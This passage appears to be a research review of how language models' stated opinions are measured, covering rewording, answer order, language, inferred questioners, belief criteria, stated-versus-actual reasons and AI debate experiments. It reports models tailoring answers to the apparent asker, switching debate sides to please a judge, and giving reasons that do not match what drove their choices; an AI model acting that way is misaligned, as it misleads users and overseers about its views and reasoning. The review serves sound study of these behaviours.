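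On the negation test, kappa can reach −1 only if the respondent agrees with half of the statements. A respondent who agreed with 80 of 100 statements and reversed every answer when they were negated would score −0.47. Most of these models leaned towards agreeing, at least on the statements they answered reliably, so the scores probably exaggerate how much the models differ from the students. The test is still well suited to finding models that agree with anything.

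Alali and colleagues found fewer reversals in more recent models. Across three paraphrases of each of 24 political issues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave contradictory answers on one issue each, and Mistral 7B on 11. The researchers sent each paraphrase only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so a contradiction could come from the wording or from chance.

They also reversed the wording of questions, for example by asking whether Russia was unjustified, rather than justified, in starting its military campaign against Ukraine. GPT-4o and DeepSeek kept their majority stance on all 24 issues, while Grok-3-mini changed on four. In their main result, 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue stayed the same under every method. This figure understates consistency under rewording, because two of the four methods added arguments to the prompt, making them small persuasion attempts.

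### The order of the options and the neutral answer

Swapping the answer labels made little difference to most of the models Ceron and colleagues tested. The exception was Llama 2 7B, where the effect was large under some instructions and small under others. Testing the swap with only one instruction could therefore have missed the effect.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five large models from different companies on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They listed the answers from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked for either an answer's number or its text. Both changes shifted the models' answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries, so reversing a list could move a model's answers closer to Japan's or to Nigeria's.

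Mazeika and colleagues reported, from forced choices, that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again ranked some countries above others. But when they used a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

The forced ranking may show only how the model breaks a tie. In a debate experiment, it would still produce a "side the model favours" for each pair of countries, possibly the same one across runs. Offering the neutral option in a separate set of runs would identify these ties before anyone classified the arguments as aligned or misaligned.

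In another experiment, the five models compared versions of a job application letter written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before their rating significantly changed the average preference on three of six cultural dimensions. A baseline taken from a one-letter answer may therefore differ from one taken after the same model has written out its reasoning.

### Picking an answer and writing one

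When Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format. Mistral 7B did the same on 23, over a third of the test. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. GPT-4 coded the texts, and its labels matched human ones in 199 of 200 cases, so coding errors can't account for these shifts.

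All 42 changes fit the same pattern, so they look more like a general effect of the format than 42 separate changes of opinion. Multiple choice may encourage agreement, or a request for an opinion piece may encourage criticism. Of the 200 texts that people checked, 158 were against the proposition.

Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compared multiple-choice and written responses to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, the model answered five multiple-choice prompts, such as whether it agreed with, supported or favoured the post. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment for sharing the post, and a second model coded these as supporting, opposing, neutral or unsure.

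In a detailed test of Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 cases, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed in 73% of cases. Among these, the multiple-choice stance matched the stance in the model's reply only 59.8% of the time. All three methods agreed in 48.9% of them, or 36% of the original 2,000. Agreement among the multiple-choice prompts alone would therefore have greatly overstated how consistent the model's stance was.

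Not all of these mismatches are reversals. Two annotators reviewed 30 of them, making 90 judgements because each case had three methods. They found 22 weak or heavily qualified stances, ten answers that missed the post's main claim, nine that complained of missing context, and five refusals. Only three of the coding model's labels were wrong. However, it mislabelled 11 of 70 texts in a separate check, so coding errors may matter more than the 30 cases suggest. Short political posts are also harder to interpret than a question like the one about AGI, and clearer questions might produce better agreement.

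### Language and the imagined questioner

Seven of the issues Alali and colleagues tested involved countries with different languages, and they asked about each issue in both languages. In 36.7% of cases, the model's stance reversed when the language changed. GPT-4o-mini supported Greece's position on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and Turkey's when asked in Turkish.

Translating the question and reversing it affected different models. DeepSeek and GPT-4o did not change their answers on any issue when the researchers reversed the question, but across the 18 translated issues, DeepSeek changed its answer on seven and GPT-4o on six. Grok-3-mini changed its answer on only one translated issue.

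The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that Turkish training texts more often support Turkey, so a Turkish prompt brings out arguments in its favor. Machine translation could also have altered some questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) avoids that problem by giving nine models the Swiss government's official texts on popular votes in four languages. It also varies how much of the text the models see, because the full version includes arguments for and against, and a model's answer after reading them no longer measures its prior.

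A Turkish prompt may also suggest a Turkish user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests how much models' answers depend on who seems to be asking, by keeping the questions the same and changing one introductory sentence. The study used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly, and measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans.

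| Introduction | Questions on which six models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| The asker is a progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| The asker is a conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Claiming to be a university researcher changed the figures by at most five points. Törnberg and Schimmel think this is because the models already answer as if a researcher were asking. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of 353 replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time.

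The effect of the Republican introduction is large and appears in all six models. But its wording, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," resembles the instructions people use to assign a model a persona, so some models may have answered as a Republican would. The smaller effect of the Democratic introduction proves little because the models were already at 70% or more and had less room to move in that direction.

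It is harder to establish that the models adapt to an imagined academic even without an introduction. A model that tends to give the Democratic answer for other reasons might also predict that the asker favours it. As Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge, a model's account of what it expects need not describe what produced its answer. Still, a model may infer an audience even when the prompt doesn't describe one, and the definition of an elicited prior can exclude only the information that the researcher supplies.

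### Are larger and newer models steadier?

Ceron and colleagues concluded that reliability increases with model size. Llama 2 70B had a statistically reliable stance on more than 80% of the statements, compared with about 40% for Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 11B. But the increase in their results is uneven, since Flan-T5 11B often did better than the larger Llama 2 13B.

Osman and colleagues found that agreement among the multiple-choice prompts rose steadily with model size in only one of four model families, DeepSeek, where it went from 22.6% for the smallest model to 46.5% for the largest. Agreement fell in Qwen2.5 from 70.8% at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 54.5% at 14 billion, and in Gemma 3 from 64.2% at 4 billion to 49.9% at 12 billion. They tested no model above 14 billion parameters, so these results don't contradict the gain that Ceron and colleagues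 saw at 70 billion.

Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, shows how much measured agreement depends on how neutral answers are counted. Tuning lowered Gemma 3 12B's agreement from 60.8% to 49.5% and raised its share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1%. With neutral and unsure answers left out, agreement was 67.8% before tuning and 68.2% after. The tuned model switched between neutrality and taking a side more often, but it didn't contradict itself more often.

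Newer models aren't clearly more stable either. GPT-4o and GPT-5 took the same majority stance on all 24 of Alali and colleagues' issues, but GPT-5 reacted much more to the Republican asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-4o's average on the Political Compass moved from −1.12 to −0.50, while GPT-5's moved from −1.07 to +0.47. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason before they answer, also changed the most on the Pew questions. Versions with matching baselines can therefore differ in stability, so researchers need to repeat the tests when they switch versions.

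GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the newest models in these studies, still took inconsistent stances on many of Osman and colleagues' posts. Of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party, it consistently supported 4 and opposed 17. It consistently supported 42 posts from the opposition and opposed 2. Few of any model's neutral stances were consistent, so most of the other posts had no stable answer.

The largest models answer more consistently than smaller ones when a question is reworded with synonyms, but their answers can still change with the format, the language or the apparent questioner.

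### How steady are people?

People's survey answers also depend on wording, and survey researchers have long known that they depend on the interviewer too. If this doesn't show that people lack opinions, a model's unstable answers may not show much either. Röttger and colleagues accept the parallel but consider the instability of models "clearly much more extreme", though they did not test their own paraphrases on people. Khan and colleagues' study uses differences between countries as its human benchmark. That comparison shows that the answer format can obscure the cultural differences a researcher wants to measure, but not that people would have been steadier if the options had been reversed for them too.

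Ceron and colleagues gave the same items to models and people, but the people were only six students, who saw all the versions in one questionnaire. The students could recognise a reworded statement and repeat their earlier answer, whereas the models answered each version without seeing the others. This probably made the students look more consistent than if weeks had separated the versions. Their score of −0.69 on negations suggests that people find negations difficult too, though part of the shortfall from −1 may come from how often they agreed.

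Pollsters can't ask someone the same question dozens of times and have them forget it each time, so they usually give different wordings to different groups and compare the averages. A researcher can test every combination of wording and option order on the same model. Four wordings, two option orders and six runs of each combination take 48 requests per question. For the 300 questions in Carro and colleagues' debates, that makes 14,400 requests per model, less than a quarter of the number of responses Scherrer and colleagues collected from each model in 2023.

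## Does a stated opinion predict what the model does elsewhere?

Suppose a model says that the teacher should report the cheating pupil, and keeps saying so when researchers reword the question or reverse the options. These consistent answers may not be enough to show that the model believes this, because a belief usually affects more than the answer to a direct question. A person with this belief would probably also advise a colleague to report a cheat, but a model may not do the equivalent even if it passes every opinion test.

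*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models took ideologically consistent positions on 46 policy questions from a 2022 survey, but sided with one party less consistently than members of Congress and Supreme Court justices did when voting on bills and court cases. The researchers scored each vote +1 if it matched the usual Republican vote and −1 if it matched the usual Democratic one. The variance of these scores is 0 for a model that always sides with the same party and 1 for one that splits evenly. The models' median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases, compared with 0.19 for members of Congress and 0.30 for justices. A variance of 0.66 means siding with one party on about 79% of bills, so the paper's description of the models as essentially split 50/50 fits only the court cases, where the figure is about 55%.

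The paper points out that the text of a bill or case seldom makes clear which side is the conservative one. A model may therefore hold a steady opinion on abortion or taxes without connecting it to a dispute about court procedure. Members of Congress, unlike the model, also have party leaders to tell them how to vote. The survey answers could still be sincere in some sense, but they would have been nearly useless for predicting votes on court cases.

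### What would count as a belief?

The least demanding standard is consistent assertion, which means that a model believes what it says every time someone asks neutrally. Ren and colleagues used a version of this in the MASK benchmark, which required three neutral answers to agree. Carro and colleagues found that all four debating models they tested were generally consistent when asked the same question repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash varied least, and OpenAI's o3 varied most. This standard covers only what a model says when asked. A developer could train a model to answer every question about AGI with "it is a threat", and the model would meet the standard even if it ignored the threat in every forecast and plan it wrote.

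Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the model instead. They propose four criteria for treating a pattern in its activations as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The pattern generally marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence.** Its values fit together logically. If "AGI is a threat" scores 0.8, the negation should score about 0.2.
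- **Uniformity.** The same pattern works across subjects, so a classifier trained on geography also works on medicine.
- **Use.** The model relies on the pattern when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

Many patterns inside a large model will be approximately coherent, so coherence alone is too weak a test of whether a pattern represents a belief. Uniformity matters because a pattern that is accurate on one subject may mean something different on another. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many philosophical accounts of belief don't require an internal representation.

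Interpretationism is one such account. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes its version from Goldstein and Lederman. In this version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. A model that always says "report the pupil" but drafts lenient letters for teachers would meet the standard of consistent assertion. An interpretationist would hesitate to attribute the stated belief to the model, because it predicts the letters badly.

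### Beliefs without right answers

Herrmann and Levinstein would leave subjective questions out of belief tests because accuracy, one of the four criteria, doesn't apply to them. But Carro and colleagues' decision to rely on coherence and consistency has some merit. People routinely attribute moral beliefs to one another based on what others say and do, without an agreed correct answer to check against. Coherence can also be tested on contested questions. For example, a model that says the teacher should report the pupil should disagree that the teacher ought to keep quiet, and its answers about similar cases should be consistent with that view.

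Ceron and colleagues tested whether a model takes the same political side on related statements. They used only the statements on which the model had passed every reliability test, and compared the results with simulated models that always agree or always disagree. Without this comparison, a model that agrees with everything would seem to have a political outlook if most statements on an issue favoured the same side.

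Still, a model playing a character can be perfectly coherent, so coherence doesn't show whose opinion the answers express. Moral questions have no answer key, but researchers might get around this by finding an activation pattern that accurately separates true statements from false ones on many factual subjects, then measuring it on moral sentences. This assumes that the model represents "the teacher should report the pupil" in the same way as "Paris is in France". Researchers could test part of that assumption by altering the pattern and checking whether the moral answer changes.

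### Predicting decisions from a single number

Smolin and Wilder turned the interpretationist idea into a statistical test. If a model has a degree of belief in a claim, one number should be enough to predict its answers to many different questions about that claim.

The researchers used three kinds of cases, 500 of each. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have secret roles, and judges whether a given player is a werewolf. In the third, it judges which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case, each in a separate conversation and after writing out their reasoning.

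| Kind of prompt | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Rating or range | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
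| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as a needless screening |

The last three examples should all produce the same decision. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet pays off on average when $4p > 1 - p$, or $p > 0.2$. The error costs give the same inequality. A model that screens at a threshold of 20% but declines the bet is therefore reacting to the wording, or perhaps to risk.

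Smolin and Wilder call the degree of belief $z$, a number between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. They assume that the answers to the 16 prompts are related only through $z$, and that the chance of a yes to decision $j$ follows

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $a_j = 1$ means yes and $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope $\beta_j$ must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without such restrictions the test would be empty, since a single number can encode any behaviour at all if the formula is flexible enough. The model's stated probability fixes the scale: the formula treats it as a noisy report with an average of $z$.

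The ratio $\alpha_j/\beta_j$ determines the value of $z$ at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply its answers change around that value. If $\alpha_j = 4.16$ and $\beta_j = 3$, the switch is at $z = 0.2$, and the model recommends screening 91% of the time at $z = 0.35$ and 8% of the time at $z = 0.1$. If $\alpha_j = 0.69$ and $\beta_j = 0.5$, the switch is still at 0.2, but the belief affects the decision much less: the model recommends screening about 60% of the time at $z = 0.35$ and 40% at $z = 0.1$.

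The test itself has four steps:

1. Estimate $\alpha_j$, $\beta_j$ and the other parameters for each model from about 80% of the cases.
2. In the remaining cases, infer $z$ from the three probability and rating answers alone.
3. Use that $z$ to predict the 13 decisions, and compare the predictions with what the model decided.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in the other direction, inferring $z$ from the decisions and predicting the probability and rating answers.

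For the strongest models, the predictions ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models and generally improved with capability. Using two numbers for $z$, or replacing the equation with a more flexible curve, didn't improve them.

Smolin and Wilder excluded any case in which at least one of a model's 16 answers was unreadable. This removed almost no cases for the strongest models, but it removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. The results for that model cover only the cases in which it followed the format.

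A harder version of the test predicted decisions in a form or domain that the statistical model had never seen. It could learn from thresholds and error costs, for example, and then have to predict bets. All three forms shared one $\alpha$ and one $\beta$, and the prediction depended on how far $z$ lay above or below the threshold $\tau_j$ implied by the instructions:

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau_j)]$$

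Predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became much less accurate for weaker ones. This is the better evidence for belief, because anyone who knows what a person believes should be able to predict new kinds of decisions they make.

### Is it enough to ask for a probability?

Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance they got from using all the other answers. This is encouraging for researchers who can ask only one question. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly poorer summary.

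A model's stated probabilities can rank cases well and still be on the wrong scale. Weaker models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. A researcher can expect such a model to say yes more often when it states a probability of 30% than when it states 10%, but can't safely apply the 20% threshold. These effects had largely disappeared in the strongest model.

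Another experiment tested whether a model holds the same belief across conversations or only within one. For each of 30 cases per domain, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five separate lines of reasoning and gave five probabilities after each line. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which line of reasoning they followed. A model's answers after one line of reasoning usually helped predict its answers after another, but they were better at predicting other answers after the same line.

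A baseline averaged over many conversations may not match the model's view in the conversation where it later argues. If the model reaches the opposite view while reasoning, before it writes its opening statement, an argument classified as aligned with its baseline view will contradict that new view.

### What would have to change for moral and political questions?

All three of Smolin and Wilder's domains have factual answers: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player is a werewolf, and whether one condition produced a higher average. The main test never uses these answers, so the same statistics could be applied to moral questions. The prompts would be hard to adapt, because a bet needs an event that settles it and a false negative needs a fact that the model has missed.

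A researcher could write several hundred versions of the cheating-pupil case, varying the importance of the exam and the pupil's circumstances. For each version, the model could give a verdict, rate how wrong it would be to stay silent, advise the teacher and draft a letter to the parents. A single $z$ would represent how strongly the model favours reporting. If the verdicts and ratings predicted the advice and letters, that would be good evidence that the model's opinion extends beyond its answers to direct questions.

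The adapted test would lose some of the original's precision, because decision theory specifies which bets a person should accept at a probability of 80%, but no theory specifies what advice follows from a rating of 8 out of 10. A model that rates silence as very wrong and still advises patience may simply believe that teachers should decide for themselves. A single number might also be insufficient, because sympathy for the pupil and fairness to the other pupils could vary separately. The comparison with a two-number version would therefore need to be repeated.

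The researcher could keep more of the original design by replacing the AGI question with a forecast of a specific event by a specific date. The bets would make sense again, but they would measure the model's belief about that event. The researcher would still have to judge whether the event's probability is high enough to call AGI a threat.

### Stated reasons and the choices they explain

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, examined whether a model can identify which consideration drives its choice. They used decisions with no single correct answer and compared the models' choices with their stated reasons. They draw on Eric Schwitzgebel's superficialism, a view close to interpretationism, on which belief depends on stable patterns in outward behaviour.

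In each problem, a model chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on everything. The model picked one and named the attribute that mattered most. The experiment covered four model families (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning.

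Freedman and Toni then estimated from 400 problems per theme how much weight each model gave to each attribute:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage over B on attribute $f$, from −2 to 2, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's weight. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety 1.0 and durability 0.5. Drug A has high efficacy and B low, which contributes $1.5 \times 2 = 3.0$ in favour of A. B is one level safer, which contributes −1.0, and A is one level more durable, which contributes 0.5. The formula predicts A, and efficacy contributes the most to that prediction. If the model chooses A but gives durability as its reason, the stated reason doesn't match the formula.

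On 100 new problems per theme, the formula predicted 80.4% of the choices. The stated reason matched the inferred driver 61.0% of the time.

| Theme | Choice predicted | Reason matches driver |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |

The 61.0% probably understates how well the models report their reasons. Freedman and Toni defined the driver as the attribute that most favours the *predicted* option. When the prediction is wrong, the driver usually supports an option the model rejected, so the model's stated reason is unlikely to match it. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the rate among those would be about 76%. In some of the other mismatches, the top two attributes contributed almost equally. When Freedman and Toni took the driver from the model's actual choice, the stated reason differed from it in 42.0% of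 such cases, but in only 11.0% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated.

The inferred drivers had a larger effect on the choices than the stated reasons. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni removed one or the other from the description. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the stated reason changed it in 36.0%. The stated reasons therefore often mattered, but less than the models' explanations indicated.

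Extended reasoning raised the match rate in all three themes for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B, and lowered it in all three for Ministral-3-14B. The match rate was no better overall, at 61.3%, when a model was asked in a fresh conversation to score how decisive each attribute was. These tables of ratings are far simpler than a moral dilemma, where a researcher would first have to decide what the attributes are.

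Persuasion researchers should be careful with the reasons they record alongside a model's baseline answer. If the recorded reason for answering that the teacher should report the pupil is fairness to the other pupils, and an essay rebutting the fairness argument has no effect, the model may seem hard to persuade, but its answer may not have depended on fairness.

### Does an opinion that survives argument go deeper?

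In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) proposed a measure of "ideological depth", a model's ability to defend its position against arguments. They took the 19 economic statements from the Political Compass Test, such as "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade", and collected free-text responses from 12 models at temperature zero. A separate language model classified each response as agreement or disagreement. The models then saw the statements again with supporting arguments and counterarguments written by DeepSeek-R1-32B. The researchers called a stance "true" if it stayed the same and "performative" if it changed.

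| Models | Left stance kept | Left stance changed | Right stance kept | Right stance changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight left-leaning | 37.5% | 34.9% | 10.5% | 17.1% |
| Four right-leaning | 13.2% | 21.1% | 44.7% | 21.1% |

The left-leaning models changed 52% of their stances and the right-leaning ones 42%. Most of the right-leaning models were ordinary models that the researchers had trained further on partisan text, because few models lean right by default. Stability also varied by topic within a model. Qwen2.5-3B kept its stance on some statements against all three sets of arguments, but changed its stance on many others more than half the time.

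Left-leaning models behaved consistently on 58% to 95% of statements, depending on the model, and right-leaning models on 68% to 89%. The abstract reports the top figures as the shares of models that behaved consistently, which the results don't support. The researchers told each model to answer as a left-leaning person, then as a right-leaning one, and counted a statement as consistent if the model successfully defended one side in at least one condition and never the other. Llama 2 13B did this on 18 of 19 statements, but this test doesn't measure resistance to argument.

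Kabir and colleagues expected models to change stance where they were uncertain. They sampled 20 responses to each statement, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy over the groups, known as semantic entropy. It uses the same formula as marginal action entropy, with groups of similar texts in place of the listed options. They then measured how well semantic entropy distinguished changed stances from unchanged ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores across ten models ranged from 0.54 to 0.78 (the abstract again gives the best model's result), so uncertainty explains part of the instability in some models and almost none in others.

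None of this is likely to separate real opinions from performed ones. A person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument still believed something before, and a stubborn person may have no better grounds for a belief than anyone else. The result also depends on how well DeepSeek argued each side, since a weak counterargument makes any stance look deep. The revised version, *PReSS* (Kabir et al., 2026), uses only the terms "stable" and "unstable" for stances, which describe the measurement better.

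A stance's stability helps predict whether training will change it. When Kabir and colleagues trained models towards right-wing answers, unstable left-wing stances became stable right-wing ones in about 58% of cases, while stable left-wing stances did so much less often. But persuasion researchers shouldn't keep only the stances that survive argument, because that would exclude most of the movement they want to measure. Kabir and colleagues limit their method to questions with clear agree and disagree sides, and say it may not carry over to moral reasoning.

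### Which claims does each test support?

| What the researcher has found | What the researcher may claim |
|---|---|
| The model repeats its answer across runs and wordings | It reliably states this opinion when asked |
| Its answers to related questions fit together | The opinion is part of a coherent set of stated opinions |
| Its stated opinion predicts advice, ratings or decisions in new cases | It acts as if it held the opinion, in tasks of that kind |
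| Removing the reason it gave changes its choice | That reason affects the choice |
| Its stance stays the same after counterarguments | The stance resists those arguments |

Of these behavioural tests, only predicting new behaviour comes close to meeting the interpretationist standard. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. None of the tests meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard, which requires evidence from inside the model.

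Most persuasion experiments don't need evidence that a model's stated opinion predicts what it does elsewhere. To classify an argument as aligned with the model's opinion, researchers only need to know which side the model reliably takes when asked, which they can establish by repeating and rewording the question. Calling the opposite argument a lie would require evidence that the opinion also guides what the model does. A model that favours one side when asked directly may take the other in a debate, so researchers need to measure its position in debates separately.

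## Do AI debaters argue better for the side they favour?

A model that says a teacher should report a cheating pupil may argue for reporting him more convincingly than for letting him off. Carro and colleagues tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, presented at a 2025 NeurIPS workshop. They recorded four models' stances on contested questions, then had the models argue both sides of each question before a judge model. All four did better when they defended the side they had favoured. But the judge may have favoured that side too, so it's unclear from the win rates alone whether the debater's opinion or the judge's made the difference.

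### From 300 questions to 145

The debaters were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The researchers recorded each model's most frequent answer to each of the 300 questions as its elicited prior. They then reworded the questions and kept the 145 on which the models' stances stayed the same.

The main text gives five runs per question and the appendix gives six, but the entropies in the appendix are possible only with six. With so few runs, marginal action entropy can take only a few values, so a model's highest entropy shows how its answers split on its least consistent question.

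| Model | Highest entropy | Split on that question | Average entropy | Questions with any split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6365 | 4–2 | 0.0106 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6365 | 4–2 | 0.0119 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4506 | 5–1 | 0.0124 | 4 |
| o3 | 1.0114 | 3–2–1 | 0.0207 | 5 |

With five runs, a 4–1 split would have given 0.50 and a 3–2 split 0.67, but neither value appears. On o3's worst question, its answers included both sides and at least one refusal, and the most frequent answer made up only half of them.

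The last column can be worked out from the averages, if they cover 145 questions. GPT-4o's highest value is that of a 5–1 split, the smallest departure from unanimity possible in six runs, so all its split questions must have split that way. Four such splits give an average of 0.0124 across 145 questions, but no whole number of them gives that average across 300. The researchers therefore seem to have calculated the entropies after discarding the unstable questions, so the low averages reflect the models' steadiness only on the questions that were kept.

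Many of the remaining questions have an obvious answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe, whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he doesn't have, or whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. Others are harder, like whether a doctor should perform a life-saving operation and pay for the supplies himself.

### Choosing a side for a particular judge

Before arguing, each model chose which of two stances to defend. Its prompt described it as an expert debater whose goal was to convince the judge and win. In one condition, the prompt also described the judge, using a persona the researchers wrote to conflict with the model's elicited prior. For instance, a model that would report the cheating pupil might face a judge who cares more about second chances than about rules. In the comparison condition, the prompt didn't describe the judge.

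All four models frequently abandoned the side they had favoured when given the persona, but rarely did so without it. Even without the persona, GPT-4o switched slightly more often before debates than before consultancies. Carro and colleagues compared the two conditions with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which the conditions led to different outcomes, and found p-values below 0.0001 for both debate and consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often before consultancies, where they would argue alone. The two OpenAI models switched more often before debates, which is closer to what the researchers had expected.

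Carro and colleagues interpret the switching as a sign that the models use sycophancy as a persuasion strategy. However, the prompt told the models to win, and a model can choose the side more likely to win without changing its beliefs. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this tension in their appendix, where they discuss Kabir and colleagues, who consider a stance shallow if it gives way under pressure. They point out that their own prompt, unlike those of Kabir and colleagues, put the model's earlier answer in conflict with the task it had to perform.

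The choice of side therefore shows how a model uses information about its audience. To learn whether the model's opinion had also changed, the researchers would have had to ask for it again outside the game, with the persona still in the prompt. They could also have described a judge with no apparent view on the question, to test whether models switched sides because the judge disagreed with them or would switch after any description of a judge.

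In the runs without a persona, where the model knew nothing about the judge, giving it the role of debater and telling it to win seldom changed its choice on these 145 questions.

### The debates and the ratings

Carro and colleagues used three protocols. In a simultaneous debate, the two debaters wrote each round's arguments without seeing each other's, then read them before the next round. In a sequential debate, the second speaker read the first speaker's argument for that round before writing a reply. Both kinds of debate ran for three rounds. In a consultancy, the judge questioned a consultant over two rounds before deciding. Debaters and consultants were instructed not to abandon their side.

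Every pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides for the second debate. With six pairs and 145 questions, there were 1,740 debates per format. In simultaneous debates, the judge read two versions of each transcript, one with the order of the arguments reversed, which gives 24 verdicts per question.

The researchers computed each model's win rate, averaged over both sides, and an Elo rating. The Elo system comes from chess and turns results against different opponents into a single scale of strength. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the probability that the first one wins is

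$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

To measure the effect of a model's own opinion, the researchers treated each model as two players, one for the debates in which it defended its elicited prior and one for the rest. Kenton and colleagues had earlier split debaters in a similar way, based on whether they defended the correct answer.

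### Who won

| Model | Elo, simultaneous | Elo, sequential |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 110.7 | 107.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.9 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | −35.3 | −59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −88.3 | −53.8 |

In simultaneous debates, o3 won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their elicited prior than when they argued against it, in both sequential and simultaneous debates, but the size of the gap depended on the format. In sequential debates, the gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and very large for GPT-4o. In simultaneous debates, Gemini's rating also fell sharply when it argued against its prior. Claude Sonnet 4 was about level with o3 in sequential debates when both defended their priors, and its lower overall rating came from the debates in which it argued against its prior.

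Consultants also won more often when they argued for the side that matched their prior, whether they had chosen that side or the researchers had assigned it. The effect was strongest for o3 and weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*, on a web page that lets visitors stage such debates, Spinelli and Carro write that alignment with prior beliefs "significantly increases persuasiveness". The study's significance tests for win rates and Elo ratings compare the models with one another, not aligned arguments with misaligned ones. One checks whether a given model beats another more than half the time, and the other checks whether all four could be equally strong. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for a gap between aligned and misaligned arguments that appears in four models and three protocols. But all the debates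 covered the same 145 questions, so a systematic cause other than the debaters' opinions could produce the gap just as reliably.

### The advantage of speaking second

In sequential debates, the second speaker won more often than the first. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, two per question, with each model speaking first in one of the two. The second speaker would win about 145 if order made no difference, but won far more than that in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, where o3 won 76% of the debates. When one model usually wins from either position, speaking order can change fewer results.

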